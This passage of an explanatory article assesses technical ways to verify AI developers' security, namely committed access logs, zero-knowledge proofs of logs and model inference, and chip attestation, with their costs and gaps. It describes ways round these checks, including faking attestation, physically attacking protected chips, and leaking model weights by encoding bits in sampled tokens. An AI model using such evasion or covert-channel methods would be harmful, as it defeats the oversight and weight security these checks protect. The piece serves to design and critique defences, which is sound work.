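If 1% of the entries break the rule, each pick has a 99% chance of being compliant. The chance that all 459 picks are compliant is 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or about 1%. The check works only if the developer sends the root before it learns which entries the auditor will pick, since it could otherwise correct those entries first. Sending a new root every day would also stop the developer from changing old entries just before an audit.

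Sampling finds widespread failures, but a thief may need only one export. If ten of the million entries break the rule, a random sample of 459 would miss all ten more than 99% of the time. For a 99% chance of finding at least one, the auditor would have to open about 369,000 entries, which would reveal a large part of the log.

### What a valid log can't show

The root proves that the developer has not changed the log since committing to it, but not that the entries were true or that the log includes every access. An engineer who gets around the approval system leaves no entry, and the developer could give one person two logins or invent a second approver.

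Developers can make the log harder to bypass by encrypting the weights and storing the key in a chip that releases it only after adding an entry. Nobody could then decrypt that copy without leaving a record, but somebody may have made another copy before the encryption or saved one after legitimate access. A two-terabyte file fits on a drive the size of a phone, and no calculation on the log can show that such a drive doesn't exist. Inspectors can search for one, but they can't be certain that none exists.

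The same problem affects proposals to verify that data centres only run approved models. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) notes that technical checks on declared work, including zero-knowledge proofs, would need separate measures to account for undeclared computation.

### Proving the rule for every entry

A zero-knowledge proof would let the developer show that all 1,048,576 entries obey the rule without opening any of them. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sets out the properties such a proof must have. An honest developer can always convince the auditor (completeness), a dishonest one has only a negligible chance of doing so (soundness), and the auditor learns nothing except that the statement is true (zero knowledge).

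The developer first turns the rule into arithmetic. Suppose the two approvers of an entry have code numbers a and b. The developer must supply a number c for which (a − b) × c = 1. Proof systems do their arithmetic modulo a prime number, so a whole number c exists whenever a and b differ. If one person approved twice, a − b is zero and no c works. The error in an entry is e = (a − b) × c − 1, which should be zero.

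1. The developer commits to the log and to every c.
2. The auditor picks a random number x from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities.
3. The developer claims that e₁x + e₂x² + … + e_N x^N = 0, where N is 1,048,576.
4. The developer proves this sum from the committed data, using further random checks on masked values so that the auditor never sees an entry.

If every error is zero, the sum is zero for any x. If even one entry breaks the rule, at most N values of x make the sum zero, so the developer's chance of passing step 3 is no more than 2²⁰/2¹²⁴, or 2⁻¹⁰⁴. The auditor can therefore detect a single bad entry that sampling would almost certainly miss. Many systems replace the auditor's random choices with hashes of the developer's earlier messages, so the developer can produce the proof alone and anyone can check it later.

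A real proof would need more equations, for example to show that both approvers were on the authorised list, but a log is small by the standards of this field. Building the tree takes about two million hashes. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, measured 2.8 microseconds of computing per hash step for the core of the proof. At that rate, the core would take about six seconds if each entry were short enough to hash in one step. The remaining work would add to this, but the total might still be minutes rather than days.

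### Proving what a model computed

Researchers have put more effort into proving that a particular model produced a particular reply, which is a much larger statement. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a prototype that proves this for a model with 400 billion parameters. The developer first commits to the weights and can then attach a proof to each reply, which the customer can check without seeing the weights.

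Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. Each proof is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Making the proofs takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. One GPU is enough, because the model uses only about 17 billion parameters for each token and FlashProve loads the weights in segments.

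Proving times have fallen quickly. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* lists a 2025 system that needed 150 seconds per token for a model with 8 billion parameters, while FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second. The comparison exaggerates the progress because the older figure is for a single processor core. noze's table also includes systems reviewed in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) and one from *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) built to work with the software that companies already use to serve models.

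| System | Parameters | What it proves | Proving time on a GPU | Does it hide the weights? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | Yes | Xia and colleagues |
| VeriLoRA | 3–13 billion | One step of fine-tuning | 122–249 seconds, about 1,000 times the plain step | Yes | Xia and colleagues |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | The main operations in a test on 512 tokens | 131 seconds | Yes | Liang and colleagues |
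| Sable | 32 billion | A prompt and reply of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds, 41–50 times the plain computation | Only for a limited number of proofs | Solberg |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | Requests of 1,024 tokens | 221–226 seconds for 24 requests | Yes | Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* |
| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion | One reply | 450 seconds | It aims to, but part of the proof of secrecy is unfinished | Song |

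These systems could help detect sabotage and substitution, but none of them proves that a developer guards its weights well. A regulator could confirm that customers are using the same model an auditor tested, and a developer could detect whether an intruder had altered a server's replies. Liang and colleagues' system lets an auditor choose the test questions after the developer has committed to the weights, so the developer can't train a special version to pass.

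Proofs of this kind could also make it harder to steal a model's weights through its outputs. A model often picks each token at random from several plausible ones. An intruder who controlled the server could make these choices encode the weights, perhaps one bit per token. At that rate, a service producing a million tokens a second would leak the two-terabyte model in the earlier example in about six months, in ordinary-looking replies. If a random seed chosen in advance fixed every choice, and the developer proved that it had followed the seed, the intruder could not hide data in those choices.

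Sable checks the random choices, but Solberg notes that FlashProve does not and that by default it checks only one token per proof. At 72 times the normal computing per reply, a developer could prove a random one in a thousand of its replies and add only about 7% to its total computing. It would first have to change how it serves the model, because both systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with exact whole-number arithmetic, which changes some of its answers. Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve-Next is meant to avoid this change, but has so far produced its main proof only for a very small model.

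### What these proofs can still give away

A proof can still reveal secrets. Each Sable proof discloses a few values from the computation, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. Sable therefore suits open-weight models.

Hiding the weights may also leave the model's design exposed. The auditor has to know which equations the developer is proving, and a model's equations follow its architecture. Liang and colleagues assume that the architecture is public. Song's system reveals the model's rough dimensions and leaves hiding its architecture to future work. For a frontier developer, the architecture and dimensions may be algorithmic secrets. A proof about an access log avoids the problem because its equations describe an approval rule that the regulator has already published.

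A bug in the program that checks a developer's proof could also let a false claim through, and a bug in the program that makes the proof could leak the developer's secrets. The FlashProve team used the proof-checking language Lean to prove that its protocol is sound and hides the weights. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, and that nobody has formally verified the program that makes the proofs.

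### Proving which software ran

Remote attestation usually takes much less computing power than proving the computation itself, because a chip just signs a report on the software it is running. It relies on confidential computing, which runs software in a protected area of the chip that even the machine's owner can't read.

1. The chip maker puts a secret signing key in the chip.
2. When the protected area starts, the chip hashes the software it loads.
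3. The chip signs this hash, together with a new encryption key that exists only inside the protected area.
4. An outsider checks the signature with the maker's public key and compares the hash with that of software they have reviewed.
5. If both match, the outsider encrypts their data so that only the protected area can read it.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test a model when the developer and auditor did not trust each other. The developer sent encrypted weights to the protected area and the auditor sent encrypted test questions, without either seeing what the other sent. The program ran the test and released one overall score. The chip then signed a statement linking the score to the hashes of the model and the test.

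Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, in a protected area created with Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They had to compress the model, which then scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for a fuller version on a GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $0.12 on the GPU, $2.61 on ordinary processor cores and $5.80 on the same number of cores in the protected area. Doing without a GPU therefore raised the cost about 22 times, and the protected area then slightly more than doubled it. The protected area was also about 100 times slower than the GPU. The team expects that a version on protected GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times.

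A security audit could use this design without most of the computation, because checking a log doesn't require running a language model. The developer would load its full access log, staff list and network records, and the auditor would load a program that compares them and outputs only the number of violations. Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, this approach could use ordinary code to compare messy records from several systems. The developer would need to review the program first, or at least restrict its output to a single number, because a dishonest auditor could otherwise write one that prints the log.

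Attestation proves that the chosen program ran, but not that the developer gave it genuine records. The developer could strengthen the evidence by having protected chips create the records as well, so that the device that granted access signs each log entry.

### Weaknesses of protected chips

Protected chips mainly defend a customer's data against a cloud company's software and staff. In a compliance check, the developer being checked may own the machines and the building. It could open a server, attach equipment to the memory and take as long as it liked, and a successful attack might let it fake a passing result.

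Current products have a serious gap. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues points out that makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to stop. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor to check the code and protect the memory, so breaking that processor could undermine the AI chip's report. Current chips also lack the safeguard the draft calls for against leaks from combined operations. The draft describes a 2024 research design, Ascend-CC, that removes the dependence on the separate processor and reports the order of operations. Meanwhile, a regulator could put tamper-evident seals on the machines or keep them on its own premises, though the second option would move the developer's secrets there.

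Everyone must also trust the chip maker, whose key makes the signatures believable. A government could order the maker to sign a false report, or a spy could steal the key. The maker may also have an interest in the result. Google designs many of the chips that run its models, so a report signed by one of those chips would be close to self-attestation unless an outsider controlled the keys. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on chips from several makers. This would make a false result harder to produce, but an attacker could read the secrets by breaking any one of the chips.

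A recent case shows how little attestation covers by itself. The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI services and watched for anyone who tried to use them. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that the AI marketplace OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs only protected hardware. A prompt can leak from software outside the protected area or from badly written software inside it, so this doesn't prove that anyone broke the security of Phala's chips. A standard that accepted attestation would need to specify which software the attestation report must cover and who has reviewed that software.

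### Choosing a scheme after December 2026

In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said the newer US post-quantum standards, which should resist future quantum computers, are unaffected.

Some proof systems depend on elliptic curves and others mainly on hash functions. Xia and colleagues describe the hash-based systems as plausibly post-quantum, and Razzaq reports that FlashProve is one of them. Hash-based proofs tend to be much larger. FlashProve's is 18.78 megabytes, compared with less than 200 kilobytes for zkLLM, which uses elliptic curves. This difference hardly matters for a regulator that receives a few proofs a month. Hash-based systems seem the safer choice until the companies name the affected algorithms, partly because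 one of the US post-quantum standards for digital signatures relies only on hash functions.

A developer could also fake a passing result in remote attestation if it could forge the elliptic-curve signatures that current chips generally use to sign their reports. An eavesdropper might record encrypted logs or weights on their way to a protected chip and decrypt them if the encryption is later broken. A minimum standard should therefore let the regulator replace an algorithm without rewriting the rule.

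### Checks that still need people

Many requirements concern facts that no computer can observe. A proof can show that a database lists every approver as vetted, and even that an approved agency signed each person's certificate, without revealing any names. It can't show that the agency interviewed the right people or noticed a lie, that guards searched the building properly, or that an employee would feel safe reporting a manager.

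Experts do not treat the technical tools as a replacement for audits. In *AI Security Priorities* by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked areas of AI security by importance. They placed confidential computing fourth, protocols for auditing AI companies seventh, a tamper-proof device for storing weights eighth and formal verification ninth. Some of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells security assessments and could gain from new auditing rules.

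The tools also differ in how ready they are. Hash commitments and Merkle trees are ready now, and web browsers already rely on public logs built from Merkle trees to detect fraudulent website certificates. A regulator could require a daily Merkle root from every developer almost immediately. Proving that the whole log complies with a rule would take new software but probably no new hardware. Today's protected chips can't be relied on against a determined developer, and better ones would take years to design. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) similarly judges that the technical tools for verifying an international treaty on AI training are not ready, and that a treaty signed today would probably have to rely on inspectors and satellites.
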